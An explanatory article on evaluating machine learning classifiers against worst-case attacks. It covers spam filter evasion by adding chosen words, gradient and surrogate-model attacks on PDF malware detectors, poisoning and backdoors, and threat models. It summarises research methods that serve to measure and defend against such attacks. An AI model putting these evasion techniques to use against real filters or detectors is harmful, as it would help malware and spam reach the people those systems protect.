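# Security evaluation of machine learning models by worst-case attack

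## Why a test set does not show how a model behaves under attack

Security evaluation of a machine learning model means estimating, before or during deployment, how far the model's performance falls when someone attacks it. The evaluator states what an attacker wants, knows and can change, then searches for the input that does the most damage within those limits. Researchers developed the method on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers, and developers now apply forms of it to language models. It is needed because ordinary testing measures performance only on examples that nobody has tampered with.

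### Training sets, test sets and the assumption behind them

Machine learning models follow rules that a learning algorithm fits to examples, rather than rules a programmer writes by hand. In supervised learning, each example has a label giving the right answer. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses an intrusion detection system, software that watches a network for break-ins, as its running case. The system's examples, called the training set, are records of network activity labeled "normal" or "intrusion". The algorithm chooses, from a family of candidate functions, the one with the smallest total error on the training set. A model that sorts inputs into classes is called a classifier.

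A low error on the training set does not show that a classifier will work on new data. A lookup table of every training example would make no errors on that set, but as Barreno and colleagues note, it would not generalise to anything new. Designers therefore hold back a second set of labelled examples, the test set, run the classifier on it and count the mistakes. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right. When one kind of mistake matters more than the other, designers count the two separately. For a spam filter, a false negative is a spam message that gets through, and a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks. Many designers also use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

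To predict performance on next month's inputs from a test score, the designer must also assume that the data met in use follow the same distribution as the data collected at design time. A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs, and with which label. This assumption is called stationarity, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, trace the limits of classical testing to it. Cross-validation and similar methods draw both the training and the test examples from the collected data, so the score estimates performance on more data of the same kind. For many uses that is enough. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, repeat a joke that a standard collection of Reuters news articles "never tried to evade your classifier".

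### What a spammer does to the assumption

Senders of spam do try. The filter they most often faced in the early 2000s was naive Bayes, which treats the words of a message as independent pieces of evidence and adds them up:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter gives positive weights to words that are more common in spam and negative weights to words that are more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Anyone who knows the weights knows which words to add to get spam past the filter.

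Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, measured how much a spammer gains by adapting messages to a filter. They used tenfold cross-validation on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest of the three penalties they tried for blocking legitimate mail, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones, which works out at 96.7% accuracy. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to each message but change nothing else. The filter missed all 481 spam messages. Accuracy was still 83.3% because the legitimate mail had not changed, but a filter that blocked nothing would have scored slightly higher. When the spammer could only replace existing words with synonyms, the filter missed 408 spam messages.

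The first figure was a fair estimate for mail from people who were not reacting to the filter, but deploying a filter makes spammers react. That reaction separates an attack from the ordinary ageing of data. Some learning methods allow for mail changing over time, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that those methods do not allow the change to depend on the classifier itself. In one of their side experiments, filters trained on the linguistics mail did only marginally worse on a second, quite different collection than filters trained on that collection. The change of source did far less damage than adding twenty well-chosen words to each message, which defeated the filter completely.

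In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied spammers who do not have the filter's weights, which is arguably more realistic. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They tested them on 10,000 later messages to different users, which was a careful test by ordinary standards. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. With both set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam, so it was clearly the better filter on the test set. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

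| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds random dictionary words | No number works | No number works |
| Adds words that are common in general English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Adds words that are common in English and rare in spam (best source text) | 112 | 149 |
| Sends test messages to the filter and adds the best words found | 29 (about 62,000 test messages) | 9 (about 69,000 test messages) |

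Random words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. That row is in effect a random-noise test, in which the tester changes the input at random and checks whether the output stays the same. Both filters would have passed easily. Yet the same dictionary of about 23,000 words contained a list of 29 or fewer that defeated either filter half the time. Noise tests measure the effect of typical changes, which an attacker has no reason to make.

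Which filter is safer also depends on what the attacker can do, and accuracy on clean mail does not show which is safer in either case. The more accurate filter is much weaker against a spammer who can send test messages, because its weights are more extreme, so a few words can change the classification. Naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat overall when the spammer could only guess. The number of test messages worth sending depends on how much spam the attacker can then deliver. Lowd and Meek judged that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts.

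### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

A doctored spam message of this kind is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err, and the added words are the perturbation. Most people now associate the term with images. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a deep network, a model with many layers of adjustable weights, misrecognise the object in it. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of more than a decade of research in the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe their group's experiment on a humanoid robot's vision system. Slight noise added to a photograph of laundry detergent made the classifier identify it as a cup.

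In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a finished model without changing the model itself.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. Someone who can add examples to the training set can change what the model learns, and an attacker has regular chances to do so when the owner of a mail filter keeps retraining it on incoming mail. The attacker may want to get one particular message or break-in past the system, or to cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. Barreno and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes an intrusion detector reject legitimate connections until the administrator switches it off. A later variant, the backdoor, leaves a model working normally except on inputs with a secret trigger. Biggio and Roli reproduce an example in which a backdoored network classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

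Privacy attacks extract information from a model's decisions without changing them. An attacker who sends many queries and studies the answers may reconstruct the model or recover data about its users, such as the stored face or fingerprint template in a biometric system. An attacker who wants to evade the model can use the same techniques first to build a copy to practise on.

Evasion is the main case here because researchers have developed worst-case testing furthest for this attack, and because an evaluator can simulate it on a finished model without retraining.

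### Waiting for attacks and simulating them

For most of the history of spam, designers learned about attacks when spammers used them. In Biggio and Roli's account of image spam, text filters had become good at catching suspicious words, so in 2005 spammers moved the message into an attached picture. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that read the text in pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise patterns, much like those websites used to block spammers' bots, and designers trained new classifiers on visual features of the images. The volume of image spam has since fallen, and spammers have moved on to other tricks.

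In a reactive arms race, the attacker studies the defence and finds a way round it, the designer studies the attack and patches the defence, and the cycle repeats. The patches can work well. Lowd and Meek found that adding words from their lists to spam cut the amount blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%, and that after retraining on spam containing the added words, both filters blocked about as much as before. But they retested with the same word lists, so they showed only that the filters could recover from an attack already seen. They assume, and hope, that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer and a filter taking turns for many rounds and never saw them settle. The filter learned to treat the spammer's favourite innocent words as signs of spam, the spammer stopped using them, and after a while they looked innocent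 again.

In a proactive arms race, the designer tries the attacker's moves before deployment. Biggio and colleagues describe this as a what-if analysis in which the designer assumes an attacker with a particular aim and means, simulates the attack, measures the damage, and decides whether it calls for a countermeasure. They claim only that this slows each round of the race, because the attacker must spend more time, skill and money to find a weakness that the designer has not already found. Designers still need to watch for real attacks, since nobody can list in advance every attack that a system will meet. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Pattern recognition systems under attack*, recommend using both approaches together. They add that an attacker may exploit a flaw in a part of the system that involves no learning, such as an error in the code that parses the input.

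Measuring the damage from an attack is a separate task from preventing it. Biggio and colleagues treat the design of secure classifiers as a distinct open problem, even though an evaluation may suggest a particular fix. The two tasks are easy to confuse because papers that propose a defence nearly always report a test of it. Dalvi and colleagues, for example, also built a filter that allowed for the spammer's best strategy. In the added-words experiment, it missed only 93 messages, compared with 481 for plain naive Bayes. However, the spammer was still attacking the old filter and did not know it had been replaced, which is one of the assumptions that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. A new defence therefore needs its own evaluation, by an attacker who knows about it.

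### Where the method came from

People were fooling recognition systems before anyone studied this weakness as a property of learning algorithms. Some experiments, for example, used fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials. Biggio and Roli date the research field to the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, which treated classification as a game between a filter and an adversary, each with gains and losses. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the adversary knows the filter. Their attacker can only submit messages and see the verdicts, and wants a message that gets through with little alteration, not a full copy of the filter. They proved that a manageable number of queries is enough for linear classifiers, the family that includes both spam filters above. When the features are yes-or-no (a word is present or not) and every change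 counts equally, the attacker can always find an evading message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek justified publishing such work by arguing that the only way to fix the weaknesses of current classifiers is to learn what they are, and evaluators have relied on this reason ever since.

Two 2006 papers covered attacks beyond spam. Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by whether they touch the training data, how narrowly they are targeted, and what kind of harm they do. Cárdenas and Baras followed the model of cryptography and asked evaluators to specify the attacker's information, capabilities and goal before measuring anything. By their definition, a system is secure only if it meets its target against every attacker who fits that description. They also warned that an attacker will start by violating whatever assumptions the classifier relies on, so evaluators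 should make few assumptions and test the ones they make.

For some years afterwards, many researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist attack better than linear filters had. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that the most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear detector of malware in PDF documents. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack did so poorly because its design suited linear classifiers. Their group at the University of Cagliari wrote an attack that followed the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most, and it evaded nonlinear classifiers too. Šrndić and Laskov then used that attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable to it.

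By then simulated attacks were common, but most evaluators had built theirs for a single application, classifier and attack. Biggio and colleagues' general framework, published in a journal in April 2014, combined the earlier ideas into one procedure that designers could use for different applications.

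## Worst-case error: the quantity the evaluation estimates

A simulated attack produces a number, such as the share of spam that gets through. This number estimates the model's worst-case error, which is its error when every input undergoes the most damaging change the evaluator allows.

### Average, random and worst-case error

Let x be an input, y its correct label and f(x) the model's output. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how wrong the output is. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

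A test set estimates average error, which is the average loss on inputs from the ordinary distribution. Error under random noise is the average loss over many random changes to each input. Worst-case error is the average loss after the allowed change to each input that raises its loss most.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues measured all three on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each change could move a colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. They drew 100 random changes per image for the noise test and ran a gradient-based search for the worst case. The table gives percentages of test images.

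| How the network was trained | Correct, unchanged | Correct, random noise (average) | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Correct under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| On images with random noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| On attacked images (adversarial training) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| To be right on most random changes (Robey and colleagues' method) | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

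Noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by three percentage points, while an attack of the same size lowers it to well below the 10% expected from random guessing.

### Two formulas

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give two common ways to define the quantity. One is the expected maximum loss within a budget:

E over (x, y) [ max of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

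Here x′ is a changed version of x, and D(x, x′) measures how different the two are. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest difference the attacker may make. The maximum selects the most damaging x′ within that budget, and E averages the result over inputs and labels from the ordinary distribution. With the 0-or-1 loss, the formula gives the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under the best possible attack, and the remaining share is the robust accuracy.

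The evaluator chooses D to suit the task. For images, it is often the largest change to any one pixel. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiment, it was the number of words the spammer added, with ε = 20. In malware detection, the size of the change may not matter, as long as the program still does its damage.

The other formula is the expected minimum distance to a damaging input:

E over (x, y) [ min of D(x, x′) over all x′ in A(x, y) ]

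A(x, y) is the set of inputs that count as success for the attacker. If the attacker accepts any mistake, it contains every x′ with f(x′) ≠ y. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer t, it contains every x′ with f(x′) = t. An input that the model already gets wrong has distance zero. A larger average distance means a more robust model. Some evaluators take the median instead of the average. Lowd and Meek's word counts, at which half of the blocked spam got through, are roughly medians.

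An evaluator who knows the minimum distance for every test input can calculate the error at any budget by counting the distances within it. The average distance is not enough. Suppose every input to one model is 0.5 from a mistake, while half the inputs to another are at distance 0 and the other half at 1.0. Both average 0.5, but at a budget of 0.4 the first model makes no errors and the second gets half its inputs wrong.

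In both formulas, only the changes are worst-case. The starting inputs come from the ordinary distribution, so the evaluator still needs a representative test set.

### Why random sampling misses the worst case

A few hundred or a few thousand random draws usually give a good estimate of an average, but they can miss the maximum. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials sees at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, which is just under 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, the results are identical to those of a system that never fails. The tester would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

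With many inputs, the worst change can be far rarer than that. For example, a model might multiply each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and add up the results to get a score. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may move each input up or down by 0.01. Moving one input changes the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can push the score the same way with every input, for a total shift of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. If a tester picks each direction by tossing a coin, the changes mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's shift.

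Suppose an input's score is 0.1 from the threshold where the classification changes. The attacker can cross the threshold with a tenth of the budget, but the tester needs a shift of ten standard deviations, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ on any one trial.

The example follows an argument by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model has n weights of average size m and each input can move by at most ε, the worst-case shift in its output is ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves any further. They tested this on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% when every pixel could move by a quarter of its range, though people can still read digits altered by that much. The best attack on a linear model has an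 exact formula, so 99% is the true worst case on those images.

The gap between random and worst-case changes is similar for deep networks and linear classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be about √d times larger than the worst-case change to fool a linear classifier, where d is the number of input values. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries, the surfaces where the output switches from one class to another, are nearly flat. For the full-size photographs used in the 2016 paper, √d is about 400.

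It is less clear whether linearity also explains why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were less linear along attack directions than along random ones, the opposite of what Goodfellow and colleagues assume. The linear example shows that many small changes can add up, but it may not describe what happens inside a particular network.

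### Why an attack gives a one-sided estimate

Checking every allowed change is infeasible for most networks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so there are up to about 10^3,780 possible images. Evaluators therefore search, usually by following the model's gradient, and report the worst input they find.

Anyone can verify a damaging input that the search finds by running the model on it and checking that the change is within the budget, assuming the change is too small to alter the correct label. If the search misses a damaging input, the evaluator records the model as safe at that point, so every miss makes the model look better than it is.

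Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an evaluator finds damaging changes for 600 of those 950. The measured robust accuracy is 35%, but the true figure for those images could be anything from 0% to 35%. The distance formula has the same bias, because the nearest damaging input that the evaluator finds may be further away than the nearest one that exists. More searching can only lower these estimates, whereas more sampling narrows the uncertainty of an average on both sides. The evaluator also has no margin of error for how far an estimate is above the true value. Only a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget alters the output, gives a lower bound.

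The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explain that a gradient search can miss the worst case because it climbs to a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss, and a much higher maximum may exist elsewhere. The notes describe an experiment in which researchers restarted the search many times from random points near each image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This gives some reassurance about this search on those networks, but restarts of one method can all miss the same higher maximum.

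### The argument for testing without an attacker

Carlini and colleagues also recommend worst-case testing for systems that nobody is expected to attack. Their argument has four steps:

1. Systems in use meet random variation that designers cannot easily predict.
2. Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails very rarely from one that never fails.
3. No random change can do more damage than the worst change in the same set.
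4. Therefore, if a powerful adversary tries to make the system fail and cannot, this is strong evidence that random variation will not make it fail either.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second is the one-in-a-billion calculation, but how much such failures matter depends on how often the system runs. At that rate, a classifier that makes a thousand decisions a day would fail about once in 2,700 years, which most designers could ignore, while a service that makes a billion decisions a day would fail about once a day.

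The third step is true by definition only for changes inside the set that the evaluator searched. Fog, a tilted camera or new packaging will usually change an image by far more than 3% per pixel. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a robust system will not fail through "*any* unforeseen randomness", which claims too much unless the evaluator searched a set that includes the variation in question. Elsewhere in the guide, they acknowledge that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but they defend these limits by arguing that a model which fails even under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

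The conclusion also depends on a strong search, since a weak one fails to find errors in fragile models too. It applies only to models that pass. Ordinary networks nearly always fail, as the 1.25% in the table suggests, and for them the argument does not establish how often random variation would cause the same mistakes.

### An imagined adversary in particle physics

Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, found a use for worst-case tests that models fail. Physicists train classifiers on simulated particle collisions and then apply them to real ones. The simulation is only approximate, and they check it by comparing a few quantities, one at a time, with real data. A network that takes in hundreds of numbers may depend on correlations that these checks miss. Nachman and Shimmin therefore imagined a demon that sits between the collision and the detector and alters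 the measurements to confuse the network as much as possible without anyone noticing. They say that no such demon exists, and they use it to gauge how sensitive the network is to errors in the simulation.

The networks had to distinguish jets (sprays of particles) produced by a decaying Z boson, the signal, from ordinary jets, the background. One network used four quantities designed by physicists, such as the mass of the jet. The other, a low-level network, used the momentum and direction of up to 64 particles, about 200 numbers. The low-level network was clearly better on unaltered simulations. At its best setting, it multiplied the statistical significance of a discovery by about 2.5, compared with about 1.5 for the four-quantity network.

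A gradient attack that altered the measurements by around 1% cut the significance by about 30% for both networks. That attack changed only the signal jets and did not have to avoid detection, so Nachman and Shimmin built a more realistic one. They trained another network to alter signal and background jets by the same rule, and penalised it for changing the mass, momentum or classifier output of background jets. At the setting an analyst would have chosen, the low-level network lost about 25% of its significance and the simpler network about 15%. The usual validation plots still showed good agreement between the altered data and the original simulation, so an analyst could have missed a real discovery without noticing a problem.

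Nachman and Shimmin showed that simulation errors small enough to pass the standard checks could cause a loss of at least 25%, so passing those checks does not rule out a serious loss. The figure does not predict how much a real experiment would lose, because real simulation errors are not chosen to harm the network. The worst-case loss could also be larger. Nachman and Shimmin describe an attack's impact as only "a lower bound for the upper bound", since a better attack might do more damage. They also did not let the adversary add or split particles, effects that physicists find particularly hard to simulate.

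The test also helped compare designs. When they stopped training the low-level network early, when it only matched the simpler one, the attack had almost no effect on it. Its vulnerability tended to grow as training continued, with exceptions that depended on the random starting weights. A designer could use such results to decide how much extra performance justifies relying more on unchecked correlations.

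### Does the worst case say anything about ordinary failures?

Many researchers object that a worst case that never occurs naturally may reveal little about how a model fails in normal use. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes account for most of the difficulty, and that making a model resist all of them sacrifices too much accuracy. In their table, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) repeats the complaint that such methods optimise for extreme outliers.

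Kindermans and Staats (2022) provide some evidence for the objection in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. On a controlled visual classification problem, they found damaging inputs almost everywhere, and many of the resulting mistakes were obvious. When they restricted the search to inputs that the data source could have produced, 90% of these errors disappeared. The remaining errors looked like ordinary mistakes on difficult cases.

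The cost of adversarial training is a reason against training for the worst case, and a designer can measure the worst case without doing that. The claim that worst cases are unrelated to ordinary failures is more serious, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that it is at least partly wrong. For a linear model, the error rate in Gaussian (bell-curve) noise fixes the distance to the nearest mistake:

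distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input value, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest mistake is 0.23 away. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. Even with an error rate of one in a billion, the nearest mistake would be only 0.6 away. Ford and colleagues tested deep networks on CIFAR-10 and on larger photographs, and most results were close to the linear prediction. Nearby adversarial examples are therefore roughly what to expect from a model that makes occasional errors in heavy noise. Adversarial training also improved the networks' accuracy in noise.

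Fawzi and colleagues showed that inputs other than the exact worst case can also cause errors. They picked a random 1% of the dimensions in which an image can vary and searched only within those. The smallest change that caused an error was about ten times larger than the true worst case, but a change of that size can still be too small to notice. This weakens the idea that damaging inputs are isolated exceptions, though finding them still took a search, and natural inputs do not come from a search for errors.

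*PRBench* (2025), a comparison of training methods, reports that adversarial training improves robustness to both random and worst-case changes, while methods aimed at random changes lose worst-case robustness. In Robey and colleagues' table, their own method has the best results for random noise and the worst under attack.

The linear example shows how this can happen. The model is right on 99% of random changes to an input if the input's score is only 0.023 from the threshold. At a distance of 0.06, the failure rate falls to about one in a billion. The model withstands the attacker only if the score is more than 1.0 away. An input whose score is 0.5 away is therefore practically safe from random noise, but an attacker can change its classification with half the budget.

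A successful attack does not, by itself, show that a model will fail often in ordinary use. The size of the smallest damaging change is more informative. If an attacker needs only 2% of the budget, random noise at the full budget will also cause mistakes fairly often, at least in a model that is close to linear. A designer with no attacker to worry about should record the size of the smallest damaging change for each input as well as the robust accuracy, and test separately on the fog, blur or simulation errors that the system is likely to encounter.

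## Choosing the attacker to assume

The worst-case error depends on which changes the evaluator allows, and that choice depends on who might attack the model. Evaluators record the choice in a threat model, which states the assumed attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

A claim of robustness needs a threat model even if nobody expects an attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that a scientific claim must be falsifiable by experiment, and that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a company says only that its image classifier is robust. A critic can make it fail by painting over most of the picture or corrupting the stored weights, and the company can answer that such attacks do not count. If the company says that no change of up to 3% per pixel alters the classifier's answer, a single counterexample within that limit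 refutes the claim. Carlini and colleagues hold critics to the same limit. An image outside it that makes the classifier fail may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not show that the claim was false.

### Goals

An attacker may accept any wrong answer or want a particular one, but often only one kind of mistake is useful to the attacker. A malware writer gains when a detector classifies the malware as harmless, and usually gains nothing when the detector blocks a harmless program.

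Attackers also differ in how many victims they need. One may have to get a specific email to a specific person, while another needs only one of a million messages to get through. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, distinguishes an attack on one machine, which it calls "targeted", from a campaign against many. Carlini and colleagues use the same word for an attack that aims at a particular wrong answer, so readers have to check which meaning applies.

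To simulate an attacker, the evaluator turns the attacker's goal into a quantity to maximise or minimise. Many detectors calculate a score g(x) and label a file malicious if the score is zero or more. An attacker could stop once the score is just below zero, but the designer could then defeat the attack by moving the threshold slightly. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) therefore assume an attacker who pushes the score as low as possible.

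In the March 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attackers' goals by the property of the system that they violate. An integrity attack, such as evasion, makes the model give wrong outputs; an availability attack stops other people from using the service; and a privacy attack extracts information. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets round protections against harmful uses.

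### Knowledge

Biggio and colleagues list five things that an attacker may know, in whole or in part:

- the training data
- the features, meaning how the system turns a real object such as an email into numbers
- the learning algorithm and the type of function it fits
- the trained parameters, such as the weights of a linear filter
- feedback, meaning the classifier's answers to inputs that the attacker submits

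An attacker who doesn't know a model's parameters can often collect similar data, train a substitute model (a surrogate) and develop the attack on that instead. The Android study ran five scenarios in order of increasing attacker knowledge. According to the study, an attacker who knows more can estimate the classifier more reliably, and so needs fewer changes to each malicious app.

Most papers shorten the list to white-box access, where the attacker knows everything, and black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues adds "gray-box" for everything in between. Its definition of white-box includes the training data, while Carlini and colleagues mention only the model and its parameters. An attacker who has every parameter but none of the training data is white-box by Carlini and colleagues' definition and gray-box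 by NIST's. A threat model that states each of the five items avoids this ambiguity.

### Kerckhoffs' principle and legitimate secrets

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which comes from an 1883 work on military ciphers and has guided cryptography since. Its opposite, security through obscurity, depends on the attacker not finding out how the system works. Biggio and colleagues warn that relying on unjustified secrets can leave unforeseen and catastrophic weaknesses.

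The principle also makes a result apply more widely. A fully informed attacker can do everything a less informed one can, so a model that withstands the best white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack under the same limits, though the reverse does not hold. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming full knowledge may be too pessimistic, but value the assumption because it gives a lower bound on performance under attack. Strictly, the bound holds only if the simulated attack is the best one possible.

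Designers may still keep some things secret, as cryptographers do with keys. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions:

1. The secret must be easy to replace, so that a leak does no lasting harm.
2. The secret must not be extractable, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

A random choice that the system makes anew for each input meets both. The attacker may know the probabilities, but learning one draw doesn't help with the next input, because the system draws again. The attacker can still look for a change that works on most draws, and the evaluation has to include that attempt.

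A fixed random vector that the system adds to every output fails the second condition. Suppose a network's three output scores for an image should be 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the system returns 2.3, 0.1 and −0.8. An attacker who knows the network can subtract the correct scores from the returned ones and get the hidden vector, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2, from a single query. Replacing the vector is easy but doesn't help, because one more query reveals the new one.

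A network's design is also a poor secret because, if it leaks, the owner has to design and train another network.

### Capability

An attacker's capability covers which data the attacker can alter and how. Biggio and colleagues ask the evaluator to specify whether the attacker can alter training data, test data or both; whether the attack changes how common each class is; how many examples of each class the attacker can modify; and which features the attacker can change, and how. Some features cannot change independently, because altering one alters another.

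NIST's list of what an attacker may control has six entries: training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the finished model, the source code, query access, and a "label limit". The label limit is a restriction, for attackers who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. Evasion requires control of the inputs, and black-box evasion also requires query access.

The attacker usually also has to preserve some property of the input. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) notes that an attacker who modifies malicious code to evade a detector must keep the code's intended function intact. The evaluator can enforce this by limiting the search to modified programs that still work.

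If the evaluator also limits the size of the change, Biggio and colleagues say that the limit should reflect what the attacker loses by making larger changes. For example, padding a malicious file makes it slower to download, so it infects fewer machines. Heavily altering spam makes its message less clear.

### The PDF malware study

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge and capability separately. They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of linked objects, such as pages, comments and scripts, and keywords in the file identify them. The detectors classified each file by counting how often each of about 100 keywords occurred.

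The collection contained 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Biggio and colleagues split it at random into 500 files for training and 500 for testing, and repeated this five times. They tested three kinds of classifier: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted counts; an SVM with a curved boundary between the classes; and a small neural network. They set every classifier to block 0.5% of harmless files and measured the share of malicious files it missed.

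Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding objects is easy because the format lets a user append a new version. The simulated attacker could therefore only increase the keyword counts. The budget was the total number of added keywords and ranged from 0 to 50. With a budget of zero, the experiment was an ordinary test on unmodified files.

They tested attackers with two levels of knowledge. With perfect knowledge, the attacker had the features, the type of classifier and the trained parameters. With limited knowledge, the attacker had all of these except the parameters, and trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by querying the real detector, a fifth of the number used to train the detector.

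The linear SVM failed almost every time once the attacker could add 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker mostly added one keyword, "/Linearized", repeatedly, because it had the largest weight in favour of a harmless verdict. The curved SVM was harder to evade. Against both, the attacker with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often than the one with perfect knowledge.

The neural network at first seemed much more robust than either SVM. Biggio and colleagues traced this to the attack, which followed the gradient of the score. Far from the boundary between the classes, the network's score hardly changed, so the search stopped after a few steps. They then added a second term that drew each file towards known harmless files. This attack evaded the neural network much more often, and the curved SVM more often too. It did worse on the linear SVM, where following the gradient alone had already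 worked and moving towards harmless files used up the changes the attacker was allowed to make.

Keeping the trained parameters secret therefore protected these detectors very little. The study does not show how much hiding the features or the type of classifier would help, since both attackers knew them. The surrogate's 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's test data, and a real attacker's files might match that data less closely.

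The curves also allow a more useful comparison than a single figure would. Biggio and colleagues consider a classifier more secure if missed malware rises more slowly as the budget grows. The neural network's results show that the quality of this comparison depends on the quality of the attack. Biggio and colleagues also doubt whether a detector can rely on a file's structure alone, since an attacker can raise the count of "/Comment" by inserting comments.

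### Budgets for images

An image has no obvious equivalent of added keywords. Most evaluators measure the change with a norm, a formula that turns all the pixel changes into one number. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which applies such tests to medical scans, gives the general form:

‖η‖ₚ = (|η₁|ᵖ + |η₂|ᵖ + … + |ηₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here η₁ to ηₙ are the changes to each of the n pixels. The norm is the total change when p = 1 and the straight-line distance when p = 2. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest change to any one pixel, written L∞. Researchers also use "L0" for the number of pixels that change.

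These measures can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Take a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Measure | Every pixel changes by 0.1 | Four pixels change from black to white |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 (pixels changed) | 784 | 4 |
| L1 (total change) | 78.4 | 4 |
| L2 (straight-line distance) | 2.8 | 2 |
| L∞ (largest single change) | 0.1 | 1 |

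An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows the first change and forbids the second. An L2 budget of 2.5 does the opposite.

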